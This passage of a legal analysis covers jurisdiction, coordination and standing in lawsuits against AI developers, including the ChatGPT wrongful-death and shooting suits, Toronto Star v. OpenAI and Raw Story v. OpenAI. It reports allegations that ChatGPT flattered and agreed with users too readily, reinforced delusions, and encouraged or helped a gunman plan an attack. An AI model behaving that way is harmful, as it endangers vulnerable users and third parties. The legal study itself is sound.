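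The publishers did not face the obstacles that defeated Walters. They obtained an injunction ordering Google to stop repeating the claims, and German law does not require proof of fault for an injunction. The court can fine Google up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *A German judge just made Google responsible for what its AI says* (2026). The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) describes the ruling as preliminary, and Google said it would appeal.

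## The ChatGPT death and violence suits: many cases in several courts

On August 26, 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam, that April. Their complaint, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, alleges that ChatGPT became Adam's "confidant and therapist" and that OpenAI could have stopped his conversations about self-harm with the kind of technology it already used to block requests for copyrighted material.

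The Raines brought claims for wrongful death, product liability and negligence against several OpenAI companies and their chief executive, Sam Altman. They sued in the city where OpenAI has its headquarters, so they avoided the kind of jurisdictional dispute Garcia had with Character.AI's founders. But more than 15 months later, there is no public report of a ruling on whether their complaint is legally sufficient, while Garcia got such a ruling in seven months. One reason is that dozens of similar suits followed the Raines' and California put them before a single judge.

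### How California combined the cases

On November 6, 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, which had represented Garcia, filed seven more suits in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four concerned suicides, and the other three came from adults who said ChatGPT had caused or reinforced their delusions. Like the Raines, these plaintiffs blamed GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT. They alleged that it agreed with users too readily, stored intimate details about them and imitated human empathy.

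Eight days later, the same lawyers asked for a Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP), in which one California judge manages similar suits from different counties. Each plaintiff keeps a separate case with its own damages, unlike in a class action, where a few people sue on behalf of a whole group. Federal courts have a similar procedure called multidistrict litigation.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted the request after a hearing on January 30, 2026. The San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) covers 12 suits, which became JCCP No. 5431, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported coordination. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which represents the estate of a Connecticut woman whose son killed her. The order does not give their reasons, but the Raines had sued ten weeks before the next families and probably had the most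 to lose by waiting for them.

Murphy stayed all 12 suits until a judge was in place to manage them. During the stay, the parties could not file discovery motions or proceed with challenges to complaints, though they still had to discuss existing discovery disputes with each other. OpenAI had filed its own motion for a stay, due to be heard on February 19, but Murphy's order made it unnecessary.

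In March, the Judicial Council, which sets policy for California's courts, agreed to coordinate a first group of ten suits, according to Mealey's *California Court Coordinates 10 Product Liability Actions Involving ChatGPT* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman was overseeing them by early August. He appointed four lead lawyers, a liaison lawyer and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs, and said he would change the team if its members did not cooperate, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The date he took over is not public, so the stay could have lasted from about five weeks to six months.

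The proceeding had grown to 33 suits by December 1, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). No trial date or ruling on a demurrer has been publicly reported.

### What coordination gains and costs

For the first eight suits alone, the plaintiffs' lawyers expected to question at least 20 company employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to collect terabytes of records. If 33 families sued separately, an OpenAI engineer might have to answer the same questions 33 times, and each family would pay for much the same work. In a coordinated proceeding, the families can share one set of depositions, documents and technical experts. Sharing helps most when a case is too small for a law firm to finance separately.

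Shared experts could be especially useful in these cases because plaintiffs who allege a design defect often have to describe a safer design that the company could have used. Describing one is hard when even the developers cannot fully explain why a model produced certain words, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay quoted in National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). But the families do not have to explain every word if they can show that a specific safeguard, such as ending a conversation about self-harm, would have worked.

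Coordinated cases often proceed through test trials, called bellwether trials. The judge chooses a few representative cases, and the verdicts help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. In their petition, the lawyers relied on a 1992 California decision involving 600 breast implant suits, which gave the coordinating judge wide discretion over how to organize such cases. They also argued that mass settlements almost always depend on combining the cases first. A family can refuse to settle, but its trial might then come years after the first ones.

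The main drawback is delay, especially for the people who sued first. The Raines might have had a ruling on their complaint, or even a trial date, by now if they had been able to continue alone. They also have less control over their case, because the lead lawyers decide many of the arguments and which witnesses to question.

Coordination also makes each ruling more important. In its filings, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service", the same argument Character Technologies made about its app in Garcia's case. In 2023 a California trial judge dismissed a negligent design claim against Meta, reasoning that Facebook was more like a service than a product. That same year, a federal judge in California instead asked whether each disputed feature of several social media platforms was a product. If Schulman accepts OpenAI's argument, the strict liability claims in all 33 suits could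 fail. The families might then have only their negligence claims, which are harder to prove. A ruling in the families' favor would help all of them.

Courts can act much faster to prevent a harm than to compensate for one. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging that her ex-boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that it had fueled his delusions about her. About a week later, Judge Harold Kahn ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). OpenAI had already suspended the account, so complying required little, and Kahn did not have to decide whether the company was at fault. The Raines are suing over a death that has already happened, so they have no comparable way to speed up their claim for damages.

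### One murder-suicide in two courts

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. Her estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in San Francisco Superior Court on December 11. According to Fortune (2025), the estate alleges that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. The case is First County Bank's suit, which later became part of the coordinated proceeding.

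On December 29, the administrator of Soelberg's estate, Emily Lyons, sued OpenAI in the federal court in San Francisco. Soelberg's estate and the estate of his mother, whom he killed, were now suing OpenAI over the same conversations, one in federal court and the other in state court. In March 2026 OpenAI asked Chief Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause *Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation* because of the state suit.

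OpenAI relied on the Colorado River doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court case about water rights in Colorado. A federal court with jurisdiction over a case normally has to hear it, even if a state court is hearing a similar one. In the 1976 case, the Supreme Court let a federal court step aside for a state proceeding that was already dividing up the water. It did so because two courts could have promised the same water to different users, and because Congress had shown that it preferred a single proceeding.

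Federal judges use this exception only in exceptional circumstances. The factors they consider include which case began first, which court is more convenient, whether state or federal law applies, and whether a single proceeding would avoid splitting the dispute between courts. In California's federal courts, judges should not use the exception if they have substantial doubt that the state case will resolve the federal one.

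Seeborg had that doubt and refused on April 13, 2026. The two suits make the same kinds of claims, but he reasoned that a jury could answer the main questions differently in each. In the ruling, quoted in Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he wrote that whether GPT-4o encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death is not necessarily the same question as whether it caused Soelberg's suicide. The failure-to-warn claims also depend on which danger OpenAI knew about. A company might have known that its chatbot could worsen a user's suicidal thoughts without knowing that it could endanger a relative.

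The judge found that none of the doctrine's factors supported OpenAI, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). He also wrote that the company's lawyers "repeatedly misstate the law" by suggesting that the doctrine could require him to defer.

OpenAI had a practical reason to want a single court, because both suits concern the design of the same model and two juries could disagree about it. If OpenAI lost on a point in one case, plaintiffs in other cases might be able to hold it to that finding. A win would help it less, because a court generally cannot bind people to the result of a case in which they took no part. But these risks arise whenever a product injures several people, so they hardly make the case exceptional.

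The motion delayed Lyons only briefly, since Seeborg ruled within about six weeks. A stay could have delayed her for years, because she would have had to wait for a state case that was waiting for others. She may still face a problem with jurisdiction. Her reported claims all rest on state law, so the federal court's power to hear them presumably depends on the citizenship of each defendant, which OpenAI was unable or unwilling to establish in Walters's case. There is no public report of a dispute about this in her suit.

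### Victims who never used ChatGPT

Adams and the victims in two sets of suits over mass shootings were killed by people who used ChatGPT. The plaintiffs in these cases must show that OpenAI owed a duty to people who were not its customers.

A woman whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI in federal court in Florida, apparently in *Joshi v. OpenAI Foundation*. She alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman and helped him plan the attack. In September 2026 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss her suit. It argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone in a way that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

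Tort law generally does not require people to protect strangers from someone else's crimes. But in Florida, a defendant can owe a duty to people if its own conduct puts them at foreseeable risk. So the widow's best response to OpenAI is probably that ChatGPT actively helped the gunman, not merely that the company failed to warn about him. She would still have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of harm and that the help made a difference. Advice fitted to his plan would make a stronger case than information anyone could find with a search engine.

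She has also responded that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Judge Conway's order in Garcia's case gives her some support. No ruling on OpenAI's motion has been publicly reported. If OpenAI wins, the case could end before she sees the company's records, including any that show whether it noticed the gunman's conversations.

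Families of people killed or injured in the February 10, 2026, school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed seven suits in San Francisco federal court in April, with more specific allegations about what OpenAI knew. According to Michigan Public (2026), one complaint alleges that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" but did not report her to the authorities. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) describes further suits alleging that public relations officials overrode the safety team's recommendation to report the account. OpenAI disputes this description of its decisions.

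If the families can prove these allegations, OpenAI will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen any danger. The families would still have to establish that OpenAI had a duty to act on that danger. The California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976) that a therapist whose patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist knows the patient personally, and ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, according to the plaintiffs' lawyers in the coordinated cases. A broad duty to report could lead the company to send the police private conversations from many people who would never hurt anyone. Limiting the duty to accounts that OpenAI's own staff had judged dangerous would avoid much of that problem.

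The Canadian families sued near OpenAI's headquarters, as did the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died by suicide in April 2026. Suing there makes it easy to establish the court's power over the company, but OpenAI could still argue that a court in the family's own country would be more suitable.

### Arbitration and the chat records

There is no public report that OpenAI has tried to send any of these suits to arbitration, although its terms have required arbitration for most disputes with American users. Murphy's order is some indirect evidence that OpenAI had not tried this in the California cases by February 2026. He treated the company's request for a stay as unnecessary once he had coordinated the suits, which would make little sense if it had wanted the stay in order to arbitrate them.

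An arbitration clause would do little to help OpenAI against many of these plaintiffs. Adams's estate and the shooting victims' families are suing over what other people did with ChatGPT, and Adam Raine was a minor who could have disowned the contract. OpenAI would have a stronger argument against adults who are suing over their own injuries, such as Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, two of the original plaintiffs. But arbitration would divide the litigation again and require separate fees for each case. OpenAI could also lose the right to arbitrate if it keeps defending the suits in court, as Roblox did.

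The parties also disagree over access to ChatGPT conversations. The complaint for Adams's estate relied on conversations that Soelberg had posted on social media, and the estate said OpenAI had declined to provide his full chat history. OpenAI can cite the user's privacy, which may still matter after death. Soelberg's estate probably has a better claim to the records because Lyons acts on behalf of the account holder. The federal suit could therefore produce evidence that Adams's estate also needs. No major ruling on chat records in the coordinated cases has been publicly reported.

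### Where the suits stand

| Suit | Filed | First reported ruling | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine v. OpenAI, California state court | August 26, 2025 | Coordination and stay, February 3, 2026 | In JCCP 5431; no reported trial date |
| Seven suits by Garcia's lawyers, California state courts | November 6, 2025 | Coordination and stay, February 3, 2026 | In JCCP 5431; no reported trial date |
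| First County Bank v. OpenAI, California state court | December 11, 2025 | Coordination and stay, February 3, 2026 | In JCCP 5431; no reported trial date |
| Lyons v. OpenAI Foundation, federal court in California | December 29, 2025 | Refusal to dismiss or pause the suit, April 13, 2026 | Pending |
| Tumbler Ridge suits, federal court in California | First seven on April 29, 2026 | None | Pending |
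| Florida State University widow's suit, federal court in Florida | By May 2026 | None | Motion to dismiss pending |
| Habib v. OpenAI, California state court | October 14, 2026 | None | In JCCP 5431 |

States have also begun to sue OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more states followed on October 14. The eight states have the same outside lawyers, and long passages of their complaints are identical, but each sued in its own courts. They mainly allege that OpenAI made false claims about safety, especially to parents, and collected children's data without proper consent.

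A state can prove that OpenAI misled consumers without showing that ChatGPT caused a particular death, and it is not bound by an arbitration clause that its residents accepted. Each of the nine state suits has its own deadlines and its own judge, who can order OpenAI to hand over documents. The Raines could obtain evidence made public in any of these suits before their own case gets to trial.

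## Toronto Star v. OpenAI: foreign courts and layered companies

Canada's largest news publishers sued OpenAI in their own country, unlike the Tumbler Ridge families, who sued in OpenAI's home state. On November 29, 2024, the Toronto Star, the Globe and Mail, the Canadian Press, CBC and others brought a claim in the Ontario Superior Court against OpenAI, Inc. and nine related companies, according to Business Law Today's *Scraping the Surface* (2025). They alleged that OpenAI had infringed their copyright and broken their websites' terms of use by copying their articles to train ChatGPT.

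OpenAI wanted an American court to hear the case, and the two sides have spent two years on that question. *Jackson v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), a later Ontario Superior Court of Justice ruling in a related dispute, gives the timeline. The parties exchanged affidavits from April 2025, cross-examined witnesses in June, and argued about which evidence to keep secret in July and about jurisdiction in September. On November 7, 2025, Justice Kimmel let the case continue against six of the ten companies. OpenAI appealed, and the Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal on November 13, 2026 (BNN Bloomberg, *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead*, 2026).

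No court has decided whether OpenAI infringed the publishers' copyright. OpenAI generally has 60 days to ask the Supreme Court of Canada to hear a further appeal. In *No Surprise*, a commentary on Kimmel's ruling, Stephens correctly predicted that OpenAI would appeal and probably lose. He also predicted that it would use the time to negotiate licensing deals with the publishers.

### The "real and substantial connection" test

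A Canadian court can hear a suit against a foreign company if the dispute has a "real and substantial connection" to the province. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the current test in *Club Resorts v. Van Breda* (2012), a case about Canadians who were hurt at resorts in Cuba. The plaintiff has to show a "good arguable case" for at least one of five connections:

- The defendant lives or has its base in the province.
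- The defendant carries on business there.
- The defendant committed the wrong there.
- Someone made a contract there that is connected with the dispute.
- Property related to the claim is there.

The defendant can then try to show that the connection is too weak to matter. The American minimum contacts test, which Garcia faced in Florida, focuses on what the defendant deliberately directed at the state.

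According to CP24 (2025), OpenAI argued that it was not located in Ontario, did no business there, and had crawled the web (collected pages automatically) and trained its models elsewhere. Kimmel still found three of the five connections. Several OpenAI companies did business in Ontario by collecting data from Canadian websites, advertising to customers in the province and signing contracts with them. The publishers had an arguable case that the copying was sufficiently connected to Ontario. They could also argue that OpenAI had accepted their terms of use by visiting their websites, which would create a contract in Ontario.

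As a fallback, OpenAI invoked *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court with jurisdiction decline a case because a court elsewhere is clearly more suitable. Kimmel rejected this argument. According to Wolanski and Taillieu, in *Ontario Court Confirms Authority Over Challenges to AI Content Use*, she noted that the claims involved Canadian law, that no parallel case was under way in the United States, and that nobody had shown that an Ontario judgment would be unenforceable.

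The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025) criticized much of this reasoning. He objected that Kimmel had relied only on OpenAI's online activities, although later Supreme Court decisions require a physical presence for a company to carry on business in a province. He also doubted that a web crawler can agree to terms of use that nobody brought to its operator's attention. Even without a physical presence, another connection could be enough, because the publishers needed only one. A person injured by a chatbot in Toronto, for example, could rely on the injury as the connection, even if the developer had no office in Canada.

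### Copying that happened abroad

Kimmel decided that her court could hear the copyright claim, but she did not decide whether Canada's Copyright Act covers copying in the United States. Sookman notes that she left OpenAI free to argue later that it does not. That argument may be OpenAI's best defense to much of the claim, because in the Federal Court decisions he cites, only the place of copying mattered.

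Meta has since won on this ground. On November 24, 2026, the Federal Court struck out a proposed class action by four Canadian authors because the copying of their books and the training of Meta's Llama models took place in the United States, according to Entangled Text's *Canadian court strikes authors' Meta AI lawsuit* (2026). The decision does not bind the Ontario court. The publishers suing OpenAI also claim breach of contract and unjust enrichment, which do not depend in the same way on where the training took place.

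Getty Images had the same problem in London, where it sued Stability AI in January 2023, alleging that the company had copied millions of its photographs to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Stability AI is a London company, so the English court clearly had power over it. But British copyright law covers only copying in Britain, and Stability said it had done the training abroad. In December 2023 the judge allowed the training claim to go to trial. Getty dropped the claim near the end of the trial in June 2025 because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

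Getty still argued that Stable Diffusion was itself an "infringing copy" that Stability had brought into the country. Justice Joanna Smith rejected that argument in November 2025, reasoning that the model does not store copies of the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on the meaning of "infringing copy".

Getty had also sued in Delaware in February 2023, where Stability delayed the case by disputing the court's jurisdiction over its British company. Getty withdrew that suit in August 2025 and filed again in California. Stability also used location as a defense in London, where it defeated a claim because of where it had trained its model.

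A developer has some control over whose copyright law applies, because it can choose where to train a model. It has much less control over where its chatbot injures someone. For example, Ana, the hypothetical user who inhaled the gas, was hurt in Ohio regardless of where the servers were.

### Jurisdiction disputes in Tennessee and Delhi

Disputes over location can also cause long delays within one country. In October 2023, Concord, Universal Music and other music publishers sued Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, in a federal court in Nashville, Tennessee, over its use of song lyrics to train its chatbot, Claude. In June 2024 the judge held that the court had no personal jurisdiction over Anthropic, because Claude's availability in Tennessee did not connect the publishers' claims closely enough to the state. He transferred the case to California instead of dismissing it.

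The transfer spared the publishers from refiling and risking a missed deadline. But they had asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order to protect them during the suit, in November 2023, and a California judge did not rule on the request until March 2025, when it was denied. An Ontario judge cannot transfer a case to an American court, so if OpenAI had won its motion in Ontario, the newspapers would have had to start again in the United States.

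ANI, an Indian news agency, sued OpenAI in the Delhi High Court the same month that the Canadian publishers sued. OpenAI argued that it had no servers or office in India. Justice Amit Bansal listed jurisdiction as one of four questions in the case, but heard the copyright arguments alongside it. In July 2026 he refused ANI an interim injunction in a 135-page decision. Geist (2026) reports that he found OpenAI's training to be "prima facie fair dealing", meaning that, at first look, it fell within an exception to copyright. The ruling is not final.

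ANI lost at that stage, but after 20 months it knew how the judge saw the main issue. At that point the Canadian publishers were still waiting for an appeals court to confirm that they could sue in Ontario. Hearing jurisdiction and the merits together is faster for the plaintiff, but the defendant may have to pay for a full defense in a court that turns out to have no power over it.

### OpenAI's companies

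Kimmel examined each OpenAI company separately, as Canadian law generally requires. She released four because the publishers had not shown that those companies took part in the alleged copying. *Canadian Courts Have Jurisdiction to Address Misappropriation by AI Companies* (2025), by the publishers' law firm, lists the six that remain in the case.

Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) describes what several of these companies do. Mall, who was wounded in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued six OpenAI companies and Sam Altman in federal court in Florida in July 2026. The table compares her account with the outcome in Ontario.

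| Company | Role, according to Mall | Result in Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, formerly OpenAI, Inc. | Nonprofit parent; governs the group and sets safety policy | Still a defendant |
| OpenAI Group PBC | Main for-profit company since October 2025; builds and sells ChatGPT | Not sued |
| OpenAI OpCo, LLC | Ran daily operations, research and subscriptions | Still a defendant |
| OpenAI Global, LLC | Main vehicle for outside investors such as Microsoft | Still a defendant |
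| OAI International, Inc., formerly OpenAI, LLC | Controlled development and release of ChatGPT | Still a defendant |
| OpenAI Holdings, LLC | Owns the technology | Still a defendant |
| OAI Corporation | Not sued by Mall | Still a defendant |
| OpenAI GP, LLC, and three OpenAI Startup Fund entities | Not sued by Mall | Released |

Mall makes many of these statements "upon information and belief", which means she believes them but cannot yet prove them. Three of the companies allegedly developed, operated or released ChatGPT, and she probably cannot tell from outside which of them made a particular decision. According to Canadian Lawyer, OpenAI asked the Ontario court to seal evidence about which of its companies hold its intellectual property, arguing that competitors could exploit it.

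Naming every company protects a plaintiff who lacks this information. If Ana sued only the company that runs the app, it could blame the company that trained the model, and by then the deadline for suing that company might have passed. Ana can also get documents more easily from a defendant than from someone outside the suit. If the company at fault has little money, she will want the others in the case from the start.

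The drawback of suing more companies is that each one can file its own objections. Federal courts also treat an LLC as having the citizenship of each of its owners, which is the problem that sent Walters's suit back to state court. Mall sued three LLCs and wrote that she did not know who their owners were, but believed none was a citizen of Florida. If any of them is, the court may have to drop that owner's company or dismiss the case.

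OpenAI's restructuring may have made this less likely. The company Walters sued is now a corporation, so its owners' citizenship no longer matters. If OpenAI Group, also a corporation, wholly owns the remaining LLCs, they are citizens only of Delaware and California.

### Ways to reach a parent company

Limited liability, the rule that protects owners from a company's debts, covers parent corporations as well as individual shareholders. If a subsidiary owes Ana $5 million and has only $1 million, she cannot collect the other $4 million from the parent merely because it owns the subsidiary.

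Companies have ordinary reasons to divide a business this way. Investors can put money into one project without risking everything they own, and a group can keep a risky venture from endangering its other work. Tax, employment and privacy laws often make it useful to have a separate company in each country. OpenAI also began as a nonprofit and needed for-profit companies to raise money from investors. There was no obvious reason to sue the startup fund, which invests in other businesses, over newspaper articles. A plaintiff who claims that such a structure was designed to avoid liability needs evidence.

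Courts can pierce the corporate veil to hold a parent company liable, and Garcia used the same theory against Character.AI's founders. The test varies by state, but judges generally look for mixed bank accounts, missing corporate records and a company with far too little money for the risks it was taking. Shared offices, directors and branding are normal within a corporate group and are rarely enough. Veil piercing is therefore unlikely to work against a large developer that keeps proper accounts.

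A plaintiff can also rely on agency. A company is responsible for what its agent does on its behalf and under its control, so Ana could argue that the subsidiary was carrying out the parent's instructions when it released the chatbot. She would accept that the two are separate companies, but she would need evidence that the parent controlled the release. General influence over the subsidiary would not be enough.

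Direct participation is often the most promising route, because it concerns what the parent itself did. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution from a chemical plant, the US Supreme Court said that a parent is liable if it took part in running the polluting operations, but not just because it controls a subsidiary. The same principle applies to individuals. Mall alleges that OpenAI Foundation set the group's safety standards and that Altman personally approved important decisions about ChatGPT's design and safety. Her allegation about Altman is general, so she will probably need to identify particular decisions to hold him liable.

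A parent company's public statements can help plaintiffs sue it over a subsidiary's conduct. In *Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019), the UK Supreme Court let about 1,800 Zambian villagers sue a copper mining company's British parent in England over polluted water. The judges cited published material in which the parent described its responsibility for standards at the mine. An AI company that publishes safety rules for its whole group gives plaintiffs similar evidence. This could discourage parent companies from supervising their subsidiaries closely, although a parent that ignores safety also risks more accidents and lawsuits.

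### Foreign plaintiffs in California

OpenAI has also argued *forum non conveniens* in the Tumbler Ridge cases, even though the families sued near its headquarters. There were seven suits in April 2026 and 41 by November, including suits by the British Columbia government and the local school district (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). The province's premier, David Eby, blamed 30 of the new suits on OpenAI's decision to leave mediation (Winnipeg Free Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*).

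In September, OpenAI filed dozens of motions asking a U.S. court to dismiss lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). Its lawyers argued that any legal action over the shooting should take place in British Columbia (Proctor, 2026, *OpenAI asks California court to dismiss lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). That same month, OpenAI was still appealing in Ontario because it wanted Canadian publishers to sue in the United States instead.

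The two positions do not strictly contradict each other. OpenAI says it did the copying in the United States, while the shooting, the victims and the police investigation were in British Columbia. But the families are suing over a decision not to call the police, and they responded in November that nearly everyone involved in reviewing the shooter's account was in California. Most of the witnesses and records on that issue are near the court the families chose.

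The families also argued that British Columbia's rules on wrongful death could leave some of them with little more than funeral costs. The leading American case, *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981), makes this argument difficult. The US Supreme Court dismissed a suit over a plane crash in Scotland even though Scottish law was less favorable to the victims' families. The Court said such a difference should count heavily only if the foreign remedy is so inadequate that it is no remedy at all. It also gave less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court. Parents who could recover almost nothing for the death of a child have a better argument than most, but injured survivors can seek substantial compensation in British Columbia.

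The families have some support from the federal appeals court that covers California. In *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), it overturned an order that would have sent indigenous Peruvians' pollution claims to Peru. The Peruvians had sued in Los Angeles, where Occidental had its headquarters, and the court thought it odd for a company to call its home city inconvenient. OpenAI is in a similar position in San Francisco. There is no public report that the judge has decided the question.

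If OpenAI wins, the judge can attach conditions. OpenAI might have to accept the jurisdiction of a British Columbia court and give up any defense based on filing deadlines that passed in the meantime. Even so, a dismissal can greatly reduce what a case is worth. In 1986 an American judge sent the claims against Union Carbide over the Bhopal gas leak, which killed thousands of people in India, to the Indian courts. The company settled there in 1989 for $470 million, after India had sought more than $3 billion.

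A move to Canada could also affect access to evidence. American discovery is generally broader than Canadian discovery, particularly when lawyers want to question many employees before trial. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI is now trying to keep thousands of the shooter's messages sealed in the California case.

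### Collecting from a company abroad

A plaintiff who wins at home may have to go abroad to collect. If the Canadian publishers win damages and OpenAI does not pay, they can seize the defendants' assets in Ontario. To collect the rest, they would probably need a California court to recognize the Ontario judgment. California courts normally enforce foreign money judgments, but they can refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction over the defendant or the process was unfair. OpenAI could therefore try to reargue in California whether the Ontario court had jurisdiction, an issue it already spent two years arguing in Ontario.

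Orders to change a product are harder to enforce abroad. In 2017 the Supreme Court of Canada ordered Google to remove a company's websites from its search results worldwide. Later that year, a federal judge in California relied on Section 230 to block enforcement of the order in the United States. A 2010 federal statute generally prevents American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments unless the foreign law protects speech as well as American law does. A German court can fine Google because Google has offices and revenue in Germany, but it would have far less leverage over a developer with neither.

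Layered companies can also make it harder to collect a judgment. An Ecuadorian court ordered Chevron to pay about $9.5 billion for oil pollution, and the plaintiffs took the judgment to Ontario, where Chevron's Canadian subsidiary had valuable assets. The Supreme Court of Canada let the case proceed in 2015, but in 2018 Ontario's appeals court held that the subsidiary was a separate company and did not have to pay its parent's debt. An American court had found that the judgment was obtained by fraud, but the Ontario court's ruling about the subsidiary did not depend on that finding.

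The problem is harder with Chinese developers. When Italy's privacy regulator questioned DeepSeek in January 2025, the company replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The regulator ordered it to stop processing Italian users' data. A private plaintiff seeking compensation has less leverage than a regulator. An American plaintiff suing a company in China usually has to deliver the complaint through a Chinese government office, which can take many months. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have recognized some American judgments since 2017, but a plaintiff cannot count on it.

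In 2009, American homeowners sued Taishan Gypsum, a Chinese manufacturer of drywall that gave off corrosive gas, and the company at first did not appear in court. In 2014 a federal judge held it in contempt for ignoring a court order and barred it from doing business in the United States until it took part in the case. Taishan agreed to a $248 million settlement in 2019. A ban like this puts pressure on a company that wants American customers, but it would put less on a developer that lets anyone download its model for free and earns its money in China.

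An injured person may do better to sue a local company that offers the foreign model to the public. Ohio lets a plaintiff hold a product's supplier liable as if it were the manufacturer when the manufacturer cannot be sued in Ohio. New EU rules let people claim against an importer when the manufacturer is outside the EU. If Ana's chatbot had run on a Chinese model, she could use the Ohio rule against the American company behind the app. She would first have to persuade the court that the chatbot is a product, which may be hard because Ohio's statute defines products as tangible property.

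## Raw Story, Bartz and a suit over future risk: what counts as an injury

A plaintiff who has found the right court and the right company still needs standing, which depends mainly on showing an injury. Families suing over a death can do this easily, but it is much harder for publishers who cannot point to lost money and for people who want a court to prevent a disaster.

### The three parts of standing

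The Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court has interpreted this to mean that a plaintiff must have suffered, or be about to suffer, a concrete injury that affects them personally. The defendant's conduct must have caused the injury, and a court order must be likely to remedy it.

The most important recent decision on the first part is *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared people's names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and put a warning in the file of anyone whose name seemed to match. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of the warning in his file. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people under a federal statute that requires credit bureaus to take reasonable care to be accurate, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million.

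The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that only 1,853 of them could recover damages for the false warnings. TransUnion had sent those people's reports to businesses. The other 6,332 had the same kind of warning in their files, but TransUnion had not shown it to anyone. The Court compared this to a defamatory letter that the writer leaves in a drawer, which harms nobody's reputation.

Congress can create a legal right and set a penalty for violating it, but a federal court can award the penalty only to someone who suffered concrete harm. If the harm is not physical or financial, judges ask whether it closely resembles one that courts have traditionally recognized. The result can depend on which traditional harm they compare it to.

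### Raw Story's missing bylines

Raw Story and AlterNet, two news websites, sued OpenAI in federal court in Manhattan in February 2024. Their owners had published more than 400,000 articles and columns online, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Raw Story Media, Inc. v. OpenAI, Inc* (2024). The plaintiffs alleged that OpenAI had removed authors' names, titles and copyright notices, known as copyright management information, from their articles before using the articles to train ChatGPT.

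OpenAI has not published its training data, so the sites relied on "approximations" of it, in which their articles appeared without these details. According to Patently-O's *Raw Story v. OpenAI* (2024), the sites also argued that ChatGPT would reproduce the details in its answers if it had trained on them.

The sites did not sue for copyright infringement itself, probably because they had not registered their articles. The owner of an American work has to register it before suing for infringement, and until July 2024 the Copyright Office had no simple way to register a news website's articles in bulk. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which prohibits removing copyright information in some circumstances, does not require registration and sets damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. If OpenAI had unlawfully removed the information from 10,000 articles, it would have owed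 at least $25 million.

Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the suit for lack of standing on November 7, 2024. *Big ruling* (2024), a post on ChatGPT Is Eating the World, a blog that follows AI copyright suits, explains that the sites had not alleged that OpenAI distributed copies of their articles without the copyright information. Without distribution, McMahon saw no concrete harm, much as the Supreme Court had seen none in the files TransUnion did not share. The sites also wanted an injunction because ChatGPT might reproduce their articles in the future, but she considered that risk "remote".

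McMahon thought the sites' real objection was that OpenAI had used their articles without paying. She wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether another legal theory could address that objection, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now*. She was willing to consider a proposed new complaint but was "skeptical" that the sites could show an injury. She later refused to let them amend their complaint.

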